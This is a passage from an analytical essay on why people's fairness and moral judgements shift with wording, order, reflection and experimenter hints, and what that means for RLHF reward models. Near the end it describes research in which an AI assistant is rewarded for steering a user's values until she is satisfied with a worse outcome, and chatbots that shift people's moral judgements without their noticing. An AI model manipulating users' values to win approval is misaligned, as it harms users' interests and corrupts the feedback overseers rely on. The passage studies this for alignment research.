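Suppose now that someone does have a settled view and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each time independently. Two of her answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of the time. If a researcher asks three times and takes the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two answers are:

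3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

So asking two extra questions removes nearly three-quarters of the error, but it helps much less when the judgement is close. At an error rate of 40%, the majority of three answers is still wrong 35% of the time.

Repeating a question does not correct a shift that a prompt causes. Suppose a prompt leads the same person to give the other answer 60% of the time. If every question comes with the prompt, the majority of three answers will favour that other answer 65% of the time. The researcher becomes surer of how the person answers after this prompt but learns nothing about how the person would answer without it.

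Random error also shifts a group's answers in a predictable way. If 70% of people favour an option and everyone errs 10% of the time, 66% will choose it. More errors pull the figure closer to 50%, but they can't turn a majority into a minority as long as people err less than half the time and equally often in both directions. Random error therefore can't fully explain the case of the two neighbours and their vacant lot, where the majority switched sides depending on whether people saw the settlements together or separately.

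### Guessing what the researcher wants

A *demand effect* is a change in answers that happens because participants guess what the researcher wants. Random assignment does not prevent it, because the treatment itself may contain the hint. For example, someone who has to write down why equal sharing is fair can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

Researchers can't observe how eager participants are to please them, but they can find out how far that eagerness could move the results. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this with a dictator game. They told some people that they expected participants to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less. A stronger version read "You will do us a favor if you give more" (or "less").

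| Wording | Share given: hint to give less | No hint | Hint to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We expect" | 31.8% | 31.3% | 38.2% |
| "You will do us a favor" | 25.1% | 28.2% | 43.4% |

The amount people would give if they had no wish to please lies between the two extremes, provided that participants in an ordinary experiment feel less pressure than these hints create. The method also assumes that people comply with hints rather than defy them. When de Quidt and colleagues had people play once without a hint and once with a strong one, about 65% moved in the direction of the hint, 30% did not move and 5% went the other way.

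Researchers can use the same idea to set lower and upper limits on a treatment's effect. For the lower limit, they compare treated people who were given a hint to do less with untreated people who were given a hint to do more. For the upper limit, they reverse the hints. In a typing task, a small payment for performance raised effort by 0.69 standard deviations. The limits were 0.67 and 0.75 with mild hints, and 0.23 and 1.21 with strong ones. Because the lower limit stayed above zero even with strong hints, eagerness to please the researchers could not explain the whole effect of pay.

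Across eleven common tasks, the responses of people given opposite mild hints differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which de Quidt and colleagues consider modest. The difference was 0.24 in the dictator game. People seem fairly willing to go along with such hints when the subject is fairness.

Capraro and colleagues found that asking people a moral question just before a dictator game raised giving by 9.4 percentage points. In the experiment by de Quidt and colleagues, a mild hint to give more raised giving by 6.9 points and a strong one by 15.2. The comparison is rough because the stakes and samples differed, but if participants heard the moral question as a request, a demand effect could explain much of the 9.4-point increase. Researchers could measure how much by asking the question together with hints to give more and hints to give less.

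Demand effects are a less natural explanation when people move in opposite directions, as they did after reflection in Kurschilgen's experiment, because a hint to be generous should push nearly everyone the same way. But his participants may have thought the researcher wanted them to act on their stated opinions, which would move egalitarians and those who favour maximising the total in opposite directions. This is harder to test with a hint about the amount. A researcher would have to vary how much consistency participants thought was expected of them.

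### Working out what a rule requires

Some fairness rules are easy to state but hard to apply. Brun (2023), in *The complexity of being fair*, studied this by asking 198 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a private school in Montevideo to divide earnings between two adult workers, as spectators. By luck, one worker had earned 10 points per task and the other only 1. The pay rate also affected how much people worked, which makes merit harder to judge, because someone who did few tasks for 1 point each might have done many for 10.

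Suppose the unlucky worker completed 16 tasks and the lucky one 21, so together they earned 226 points. At the higher rate of pay, the unlucky worker would have completed 26. The table shows what four rules would give her, how many pupils said they favoured each rule, and how often those pupils' actual divisions came within 5 percentage points of what their rule required.

| Rule | Unlucky worker's fair share | Pupils who favoured it | Divisions that matched it |
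|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 113 | 13% | 64% |
| Each keeps what they earned | 16 | 11% | 46% |
| In proportion to tasks completed | 98 | 51% | 44% |
| In proportion to tasks they would have completed for equal pay | 125 | 25% | 25% |

Only the equal split requires no information about the case. To follow the last rule, a pupil has to guess about something that never happened and then calculate with that guess. She might give the unlucky worker 100 points one time and 125 another just because her guess has improved, without any change in her ideal.

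Older pupils and those who scored higher on a reasoning test followed the rules they favoured more closely. Older pupils were also almost twice as likely to favour the rule about equal pay. Brun infers that people may avoid a rule they find hard to apply. If so, the difficulty of the calculation affects which rule people choose as well as how accurately they follow it, and some people who split equally in other experiments might prefer a harder rule if somebody did the arithmetic for them.

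Brun tested this by telling some pupils how many tasks each worker would have completed for equal pay. If the information had only helped pupils apply a rule they already held, it should mainly have affected those who favoured the equal-pay rule. Their average division hardly changed, although their individual divisions may have become more accurate, since guesses that are too high and too low cancel out in an average. Instead, pupils who favoured paying for completed tasks gave the unlucky worker about 6 percentage points more of the total. Brun's explanation is that uncertainty had kept them from considering what the workers would have done. But the pupils named their favourite rule only after making their divisions, so the information may have influenced which rule they named.

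Other pupils had to estimate the missing numbers themselves before dividing the money, with prizes for accuracy, but this had no detectable effect on how they divided it. Telling people to think about a consideration evidently works less well than telling them the facts, at least when the facts are hard to guess.

### Attention, or nothing there to report

Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often form a view only when asked for it, while all the explanations so far assume they already have one. He begins with an old joke, retold by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which one baseball umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks much of what people report about their preferences is like the third umpire's calls.

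His main evidence concerns gambles. In a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people compared two bets:

- a safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5

The safe bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

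Behaving this way is costly. Suppose a woman values the long shot at 15 chips and the safe bet at 8, but would rather play the safe bet. A dealer can sell her the long shot for 15, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8. She has lost 7 chips without playing either bet, and the dealer can start again. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein found some people who persisted in such a pattern.

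If people had a ranking of the bets in their heads, choosing and pricing should both reveal it, just as a pan balance and a spring scale both show which of two stones is heavier. Slovic calls this requirement *procedure invariance*. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the reported reversals, using real incentives and controlling for many possible flaws, but still found them.

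The finding extends to questions closer to fairness. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving lives is an excellent one, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

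That explanation seems to describe a shift of attention more than the absence of any value. People care about both lives and money, and each procedure draws more attention to one of them. Naming a price draws attention to the money a bet could pay, because a price is also an amount of money. One of the experiments with gambles supports this reading, since reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners and cinema passes instead of cash.

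To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to show people all the relevant information and see whether the difference disappears. Evers and colleagues came close by translating bonuses from points into money, or from money into points. This removed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the two groups' average ratings, so most of the gap came from people who had not thought of the other unit or had not done the conversion. The rest depended on which unit people had seen first. The order should not have mattered if people already had a settled view, so this remaining gap is better evidence than the original one that people construct their views when asked.

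Slovic limits his claim that people construct their views as they go to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He also reports that preference reversals eventually disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The kidney experiment fits this limited claim. On the lopsided pairs, people gave the same answer almost every time, so they either had a view already or constructed the same one each time, and the difference matters little in practice.

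### The case for trusting reflected answers

When a person's answer changes after reflection, it seems natural to trust the later one. The reasoning might go like this:

1. Reflection removes mistakes.
2. Reflection adds no new bias.
3. A person's values are what she would endorse if she made no mistakes.
4. So her answer after reflection is better evidence of her values than her answer before it.

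The claim that reflection removes mistakes is plausible for some kinds of mistake. Most of Jancewicz's interviewees changed one of their two conflicting answers after she pointed out the conflict, but they didn't have to find it themselves. Other mistakes are harder for people to notice in their own thinking, and they may not find them however long they reflect.

Philosophers who specialise in ethics ought to be good at looking. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, the order in which philosophers read a set of moral cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. A larger study followed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways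 of saving five people from a runaway boxcar:

- *Switch*: divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
- *Push* or *Drop*: stop the boxcar with someone's body, either by pushing a hiker in front of it or by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

Participants rated each action from extremely good to extremely bad. Many philosophers think the difference between the cases matters a great deal, and others think it doesn't matter at all. Both views are respectable, but the order of the cases should not affect the ratings.

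| Gave both cases the same rating | Switch came first | Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Philosophers showed about the same order effect as everyone else. In one analysis the effect looked slightly smaller among them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. People who said they had held a stable opinion about such cases before the experiment were no less affected by the order.

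Half of the participants were also told to reflect on arguments for both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and the computer accepted no answer from them for 15 seconds. They took a median of 98 seconds on the opening case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection made them less likely to give both cases the same rating (39% did, compared with 54% of the others). It did not reduce the order effect, although the study was probably large enough to detect even a small reduction.

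The wording of a question had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster that would kill 800 people (600 in another version) and chose between a programme that would save a fixed number for certain and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded as the number of people who would be saved, and 79% chose it when they were worded as the number who would die. Random error cannot be the main cause, because the majority choice reversed. Reflection again did not reduce the effect.

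The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that both answers may be sensible, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 will die" as "at least 400". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing would know the numbers were meant to be exact. They add that if Mandel were right, the wording should have influenced answers to the next scenario just as much, but it had less influence there. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

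These cases concern death rather than the division of money, and a minute and a half is a short time to think. But the participants had the best training available, and many had been thinking about the boxcar case for years. The order of the questions will probably also affect a member of the public who spends two minutes on a question about fair pay.

### When reflection adds a bias

The order effect also casts doubt on the claim that reflection adds no bias. People rated Switch one point worse on a seven-point scale when it came after one of the other cases. They seem to have noticed a similarity between the cases and brought their judgement of Switch into line with what they had just said. Wanting one's judgements to be consistent is a virtue in a thinker, but here it made people's answers depend on the order of the cases.

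Reflection can introduce bias in other ways. Konow's stakeholders had time to find a reason why they deserved their higher pay rate. In the animated debate that Cookson and colleagues showed, most viewers ended up near the position of the character who spoke last and longest. Any order in which a designer presents the arguments can favour some of them.

Reflection can add some bias and still improve answers overall if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces, but even that is not guaranteed. Suppose 20 out of 100 people give an answer that doesn't match their values. If reflection corrects half of these answers but makes 15% of the other 80 wrong, the number of wrong answers rises from 20 to 22.

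A survey can become less accurate even when fewer people answer wrongly, if their mistakes lean in one direction. Suppose half of a population favours equal shares. If 20% of the people on each side answer wrongly at random, the mistakes cancel and the survey result is still 50%. If instead a slanted reflection exercise persuades 10% of those who opposed equal shares, only 5% of all answers are wrong, but the result is 55%.

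### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who trust reflection usually mean something more thorough than a delay or a questionnaire. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a method he calls *reflective equilibrium*. A person starts with her considered judgements, leaving out those she made while upset, without much confidence, or with something to gain. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she may revise either, and she keeps revising until they fit. In the more ambitious version, now called wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

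Andersson and colleagues had people take one step of Rawls's method by showing them that their choices broke a principle they had accepted. Most kept their choices and gave up the principle, which the method allows.

The lottery for families in Kenya shows how the method works and where its limits are. Suppose a judge gave all her tickets to household B before the draw and split them equally after it, and is unhappy to learn that household A had a 75% chance overall. She can decide that an even chance at the start matters most and leave the tickets with B after the draw, or decide that equal treatment of everyone who could still win matters most and accept the 75%. Either choice makes her views consistent, so reflection removes the contradiction without determining what should replace it. Her choice may depend on which option she happened to think about first.

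Rawls left open whether a person could reach more than one equilibrium. That was reasonable for his purposes, since he was proposing a way to work on a theory of justice. But the question matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the result as evidence of what a person values. If the person could have reached a different equilibrium, the one they did reach is weak evidence that they were already heading towards it.

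Another objection is that people may adopt principles to rationalise reactions they had for other reasons. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Push and Drop both involve killing someone as a means, so the doctrine applies equally to both. But 60% of the non-philosophers who had read about Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had read about Drop. Apparently some people disliked shoving a man with their own hands and chose a principle that condemned it for a different reason. Among philosophers the figures were 63% and 57%, a difference that may be due to chance.

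The evidence that order affects principles is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In the larger study, 59% and 62% did, a small difference in the opposite direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that few of the later participants judged the cases under conditions close to the original ones, so the larger study could not properly test the earlier result. For now, it is safer to say that order affects people's judgements about cases than that it affects their principles.

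Reflection may change nothing, as in Marseille, or make people disagree more, but neither result is much of an objection to reflective equilibrium as a guide to one person's values. An answer that survives reflection may have been free of mistakes, or it may contain mistakes that the exercise could not expose. Two people who disagree more after reflection may both be reporting their own values more accurately. Growing disagreement is a problem only for those who expected reflection to reveal values that everyone shares.

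Defenders of the method can also reply that unreflected answers are no less open to bias. In the study of philosophers, the people who answered without a delay showed order effects just as large. If both answers have the same bias, the reflected one still looks preferable, because it at least had a chance to benefit from better reasoning. This is a fair point against returning to first impressions, but it supports only a modest preference for reflected answers, and it doesn't apply where the reflection contained a slant that the original question lacked.

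Another reply is that researchers can test whether the order of the arguments affects the answer. They can lead people through the same arguments in opposite orders, then show each person both answers and ask which one they stand by. If people settle on the same answer after either order, the order is unlikely to explain it. Weidinger and colleagues did something related when they asked people to choose again after the veil of ignorance was lifted, although nothing was at stake by then.

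### If there was no value to find

The claim that a person's values are what she would endorse if she made no mistakes assumes that there is something definite she would endorse. If Slovic is right about a particular question, she had no view on it beforehand and could have endorsed any of several views after careful thought. In that case, she forms her value while reflecting rather than discovering one she already had.

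The result may still have some authority. Slovic cites an argument by Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and himself about surveys that ask what a wetland or clean air is worth to people. Since respondents build their answers during the survey, the three propose that researchers should help them build well, by taking them systematically through each consideration, rather than try to uncover values that already exist. An answer built this way deserves respect because the person had the relevant facts, understood the trade-offs and can defend her decision, even if she would have answered differently a week earlier.

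When people answer a survey after being taken through the considerations, their answers show what they conclude after that particular process. Another careful process might have led them to a different conclusion. Their answers may also be a poor guide to how they will act later, when nobody takes them through the considerations.

It also makes whoever runs the process partly responsible for the result. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, saw this problem in medicine. Doctors had come to think of themselves as advisers who supply information and leave the decision to the patient. But if the patient's preference takes shape during the conversation, a doctor who explains the options helps to form it and can't hand over all responsibility for the decision. MacLean offers no simple rule for avoiding domination, beyond making the conversation longer and more of an exchange.

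The argument for trusting reflected answers therefore holds only in some cases. A later answer is better evidence than an earlier one when we can identify the mistake that reflection corrected, such as a wrong conversion or an unnoticed contradiction, and the person would have reached the same answer if the arguments had come in a different order. If only the first condition holds, she has corrected a mistake, but a different order might have led her to another answer. If neither holds, we know only that her answer changed after she reflected.

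## Learning people's values from answers that depend on the question

Developers of AI systems collect many human judgements and usually treat each answer as a measure of what the person values. The standard method for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses. Developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, and train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers use similar methods to learn moral judgements directly, such as judgements about who should receive a kidney.

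### One stable scale plus random error

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every option a score r. The chance that a person chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When the scores are equal, she chooses A half the time. She chooses A 73% of the time if it is ahead by 1 point and 90% of the time if it is ahead by 2.2 points. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

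The formula allows for mistakes, especially on close calls, but it assumes that the scores stay the same however someone asks the question. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes this as assuming that preferences are "method-independent". Developers who collect only one judgement per pair rely heavily on this assumption, because they would never notice if another wording reversed the answer.

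Developers may also discard information that would help them learn people's values. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they commonly train on rankings, and some early projects recorded the strength of people's preferences on an eight-point scale but kept only which response they preferred. A near-tie then counts as much as a strong preference, although rewording the question can probably reverse the near-tie more easily.

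### A person who takes 800 and then 600

Suppose a person thinks an equal split of 1,000 is fair. She takes 800 when nobody prompts her and 600 after answering questions about fairness. In the model of ideals and weights, where she takes her fair share plus γ/β of the total, β/γ is about 3.3 for the first choice and 10 for the second.

A developer has 50 of her answers from each condition but did not record which condition each answer came from. If he fits one ideal and one weight to all 100, the best prediction is 700, an amount she never took, with a β/γ of 5. This fit treats her two steady habits as one habit with random errors of 100 in either direction, and more answers in the same mix would only make the estimate of 700 more precise.

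The estimate also depends on what share of her answers came from each condition. If three-quarters had come from the unprompted condition, the model would predict 750. The estimate of her values therefore partly reflects how the developer happened to schedule the questions.

The same thing happens with comparisons. Suppose she chooses between keeping 800 and keeping 600, and picks 800 in 90% of cases without a prompt and in 10% after reflection. The pooled figure is 50%, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both options the same score, as if she were indifferent, though she had a clear preference in both conditions.

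*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the pooled probability as the average of the probabilities in each state of the rater, weighted by how common that state is in the data. If states vary at random around a stable preference, their effects fade as the data grow, but the effect of a common state that pushes answers in one direction remains. The paper concerns raters under stress and offers a hypothesis without new data, but the arithmetic applies to any condition that changes answers.

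Pooling two people's answers causes a similar problem. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example in which two annotators judge coffee at various temperatures. A model fitted as if all the judgements came from one annotator captures the tastes of neither.

The error is harmless for some purposes. The person who takes 800 one time and 600 the other thinks 500 is fair both times, and a system that divides money between two strangers on her behalf needs to know only that ideal. The weight she gives fairness against her own gain matters when the system handles her own money.

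### When the ideal moves as well

Suppose that reflection changes her ideal too, and that she has invested twice as much as her partner. At first she is a liberal egalitarian who thinks her fair share is 667, and her β/γ is 7.5. After reflection she is a strict egalitarian with a β/γ of 10. She again takes 800 before reflection and 600 after it, so we can detect the change in her ideal only from her answers when she is the smaller investor.

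| | Takes as larger investor | Takes as smaller investor |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the weight changes** | | |
| Before reflection | 800 | 800 |
| After reflection | 600 | 600 |
| Pooled prediction | 700 | 700 |
| **The ideal changes too** | | |
| Before reflection | 800 | 467 |
| After reflection | 600 | 600 |
| Pooled prediction | 700 | 533 |

In the second case, the pooled predictions imply that she thinks the larger investor should get 583, halfway between 667 and 500, although she has never believed this. If the developer allows only the two recognised rules, both fit her pooled answers equally well.

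A system that divides money between strangers would now also go wrong, giving the larger investor 583, which she would have called too little before reflecting and too much afterwards. If the developer knew which answers came from which condition, he could recover both 667 and 500, but he would still have to decide which to use.

### Instability in real training data

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for such instability in two public datasets. In one, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request with different technical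 wording.

The other dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of responses from 21 language models. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that she had no real preference about a greeting. They may be right, but PRISM participants usually rated up to four responses to the same message, so her score may also have depended on how good the other responses were.

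Wu tested whether people recognise their own choices. Fifty participants picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps. A written justification is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference. The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, since a person can choose for a good reason, then forget the text and trust the page.

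Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed. Reversing 10% at random lowered the models' accuracy by less than a percentage point, so an ordinary check would probably miss it. Reversing the 30% of choices that were the closest calls nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage. If prompts and formats mainly affect close calls, as seems likely, they could seriously distort what reward models learn.

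Answers also depend on whether people give ratings or rankings. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people scored responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two sets of scores implied different orders in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, because a seven-point scale produces many of them.

Rankings make people agree more with one another than ratings do. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares the two formats for judgements of aesthetic quality. Individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored single items. One reason is that people use scales differently. Some annotators gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others 81%. However, agreement does not prove that a format brings out what people value, because a side-by-side comparison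 can lead everyone to notice the same feature and neglect another.

Combining the formats could help in theory. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) offers algorithms that learn much faster from ratings and rankings together than from rankings alone, if the ratings agree with the scale behind the rankings. The 58% disagreement is a reason to check for that agreement before combining them.

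### Recording the condition

The simplest remedy is to record how each answer was obtained, including the wording, the format, the order of the options and what the person had just been doing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF datasets often include timestamps but seldom record what raters had seen before or how long they had been working. Developers should also assign people to conditions at random. Otherwise, a difference between reflected and unreflected answers may be due only to differences in who was willing to spend time reflecting.

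The model then needs one more term. For a person who takes y out of X,

y = m + (γ/β + δ × reflected) × X

where "reflected" is 1 after reflection and 0 otherwise. In the example with a fixed ideal, γ/β is 0.3 and δ is −0.2, and the formula predicts 800 and 600 correctly. If her ideal can change, m needs a term of its own, and the developer needs her answers in both roles to estimate it.

Reflection moved some of Kurschilgen's participants towards equality and others towards the largest total, so a single average shift δ would describe neither group. Estimating a separate δ for each person takes far more answers than developers usually have.

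Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how serious this shortage is. They analysed 29,347 responses that 1,396 PRISM participants had rated. Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but they had a median of six conversations each, so the researchers could estimate these personal weights only poorly. Adding personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's choices together. Chen and colleagues also cite PRISM-X, a study in which 530 of the participants returned two years later, which found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own preferences.

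Recording the condition is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and shows whether an average combines two different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer statistical models can already capture such patterns, which is largely right for prediction. A model with the extra term predicts the person in the example perfectly, but it predicts two answers, and the formula gives no reason to favour either.

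### Keeping the answers that agree

Another approach is to ask in several ways and rely on the answers that stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating questions over time, rewording them, changing the order of the options, and checking whether answers to related questions are consistent. If the person in the example divides strangers' money equally every time, before and after reflection, a system can use equal division as her ideal with some confidence, even though the amount she takes for herself varies.

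People can answer consistently and still mean different things. One annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass a test of stability, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Chen and colleagues found a related problem with stated priorities. Participants who said an attribute mattered to them favoured models that *other people* perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on an automatic measure of it. Whether participants seemed to follow their priorities therefore depended on how the researchers measured the attribute. More concrete statements were easier to use, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

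Removing inconsistent people is riskier than removing inconsistent answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness.

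People may also give inconsistent answers because they see degrees of harm, which leaves them more room to vary than someone who gives nearly everything 100. Filtering out inconsistent people would then remove those with more moderate views, and the result would look cleaner because a real disagreement had disappeared. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

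Keeping only stable answers also leaves a system without guidance where it most needs it. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, the least stable choices were the ones people disagreed about.

### Separating the ideal from the weight

A system can learn a person's fairness ideal from her decisions as a spectator, and how much weight she gives that ideal from decisions about her own money. Both estimates depend on describing the ideal correctly, which is harder when the ideal is more complicated than an equal split.

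In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. AI researchers often represent such judgements with a linear model, in which every extra year on the waiting list adds the same number of points. Half the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

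A linear model would fit these rules poorly, and a developer might blame the resulting errors on the person. If waiting time matters to her only after five years, she will ignore the difference between one year and three but care a great deal about the difference between three and seven. Her answers will look inconsistent under a model that assigns a fixed value to each year, even though she is applying the same rule throughout.

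Even so, four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of some decisions. Explaining a choice to an interviewer is a form of reflection, so interviewing people to learn their rules may also change those rules.

### Changing people's answers to suit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) try to get people to answer in the way a preference model assumes, rather than finding a model that fits people's answers.

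Participants in one study compared routes in a delivery game after learning how many points each event was worth. Under one model, people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Under another, they prefer the route with fewer bad decisions, even if its rewards are still to come. In randomized experiments, showing the number used by a model beside each route made answers fit that model better, and so did teaching people to calculate it. Changing only the question improved the fit in some settings. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in a new one, the simpler points rule carried over but the other did not.

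This works in a game because everyone has learned the same scoring system, so the researchers can change how people compare routes without changing what counts as a good outcome. No such scoring system exists for fairness. If a developer teaches people to compare divisions by their total, their answers will fit his model, but he can't tell whether they have only learned a way of answering or have come to care more about the total.

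### Learning values through dialogue

If people often form their views while answering, a system could help them form those views well. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks a person to judge a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and explain each judgement. A language model then guesses which features she is using and suggests others she might consider. She says which features matter and why, and can revise her earlier judgements. Next, the system asks her about an example where its prediction is least certain. Finally, the language model reads the whole conversation and judges new cases as it expects she would.

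In one study, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples among other agents' orchards. In another, 9 participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare. Participants in both studies then labelled 50 cases. The baseline in the table also used people's explanations of examples, but without the reflective dialogue.

| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
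|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person, 30 labelled cases | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network for everyone, 30 labelled cases each | 48% | 77% |

(The figures for respectful behaviour give equal weight to cases that the person called respectful and disrespectful, so guessing would score 50%.)

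The dialogue did best where people disagreed most about what the value meant, and it needed only four examples. For the self-driving car, simple networks with more labels did clearly better than the dialogue. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is weak by current standards, so a newer language model might narrow that gap.

The dialogue could have outperformed the baseline by changing people's standards and recording the change, so the comparison does not show that it uncovered values they already had. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and several had revised their idea of respect because of features the system suggested. The system then used the same conversation to predict their labels. A fairer test would have some people label cases without any dialogue, or label them again a week later.

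*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) had earlier proposed a way to combine many people's reflections. Each entry in its *moral graph* has a context and two "values cards", the second of which is considered wiser than the first in that context. For example, if one card recommends equal shares and another recommends shares that reflect effort, the graph could rank the second higher for a work bonus but leave the two unranked for an inheritance.

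This keeps context that would be lost in a single score. But calling one card "wiser" is also a judgement, and people, including experts, may judge differently depending on which card they read first.

### When the interviewer changes the answer

Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe what can go wrong when a system affects the values it is supposed to serve. They replace the single reward function, R, usually used to describe an AI agent's task with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for what the person currently values. The agent's actions can change θ, so the same outcome may score badly before a conversation and well after it. They show that existing training methods can reward an agent for questionable influence on people's values.

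Suppose the only division of money an assistant can obtain leaves its user with 600. She wants 800 and will be disappointed, but if the assistant first asks her some questions about fairness, she will want only 600 and be satisfied. If developers reward the assistant for her satisfaction, it will learn to ask the questions first. Her final rating will be the same whether the questions helped her think or led her to give up on money she had good reason to want.

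Later experiments have tested whether AI systems can change people's moral judgements in this way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and strictness about those they had rated below 5.

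| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Chatbot discussed something else | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

These averages come from the 26 people who had acts of both kinds and returned for the follow-up. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, which would look just like persuasion here. The steady control average doesn't rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings whose movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

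They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the persuasive chatbot neither more convincing nor less likeable than the neutral one. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports a similar influence on 165 people who judged moral dilemmas after seeing answers that contradicted generally accepted norms. An AI that gave reasons for its answers affected their opinions about as much as a human majority did.

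Both of those systems pushed for particular answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested chatbots that were meant to be neutral. They recruited 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Three-quarters of the participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

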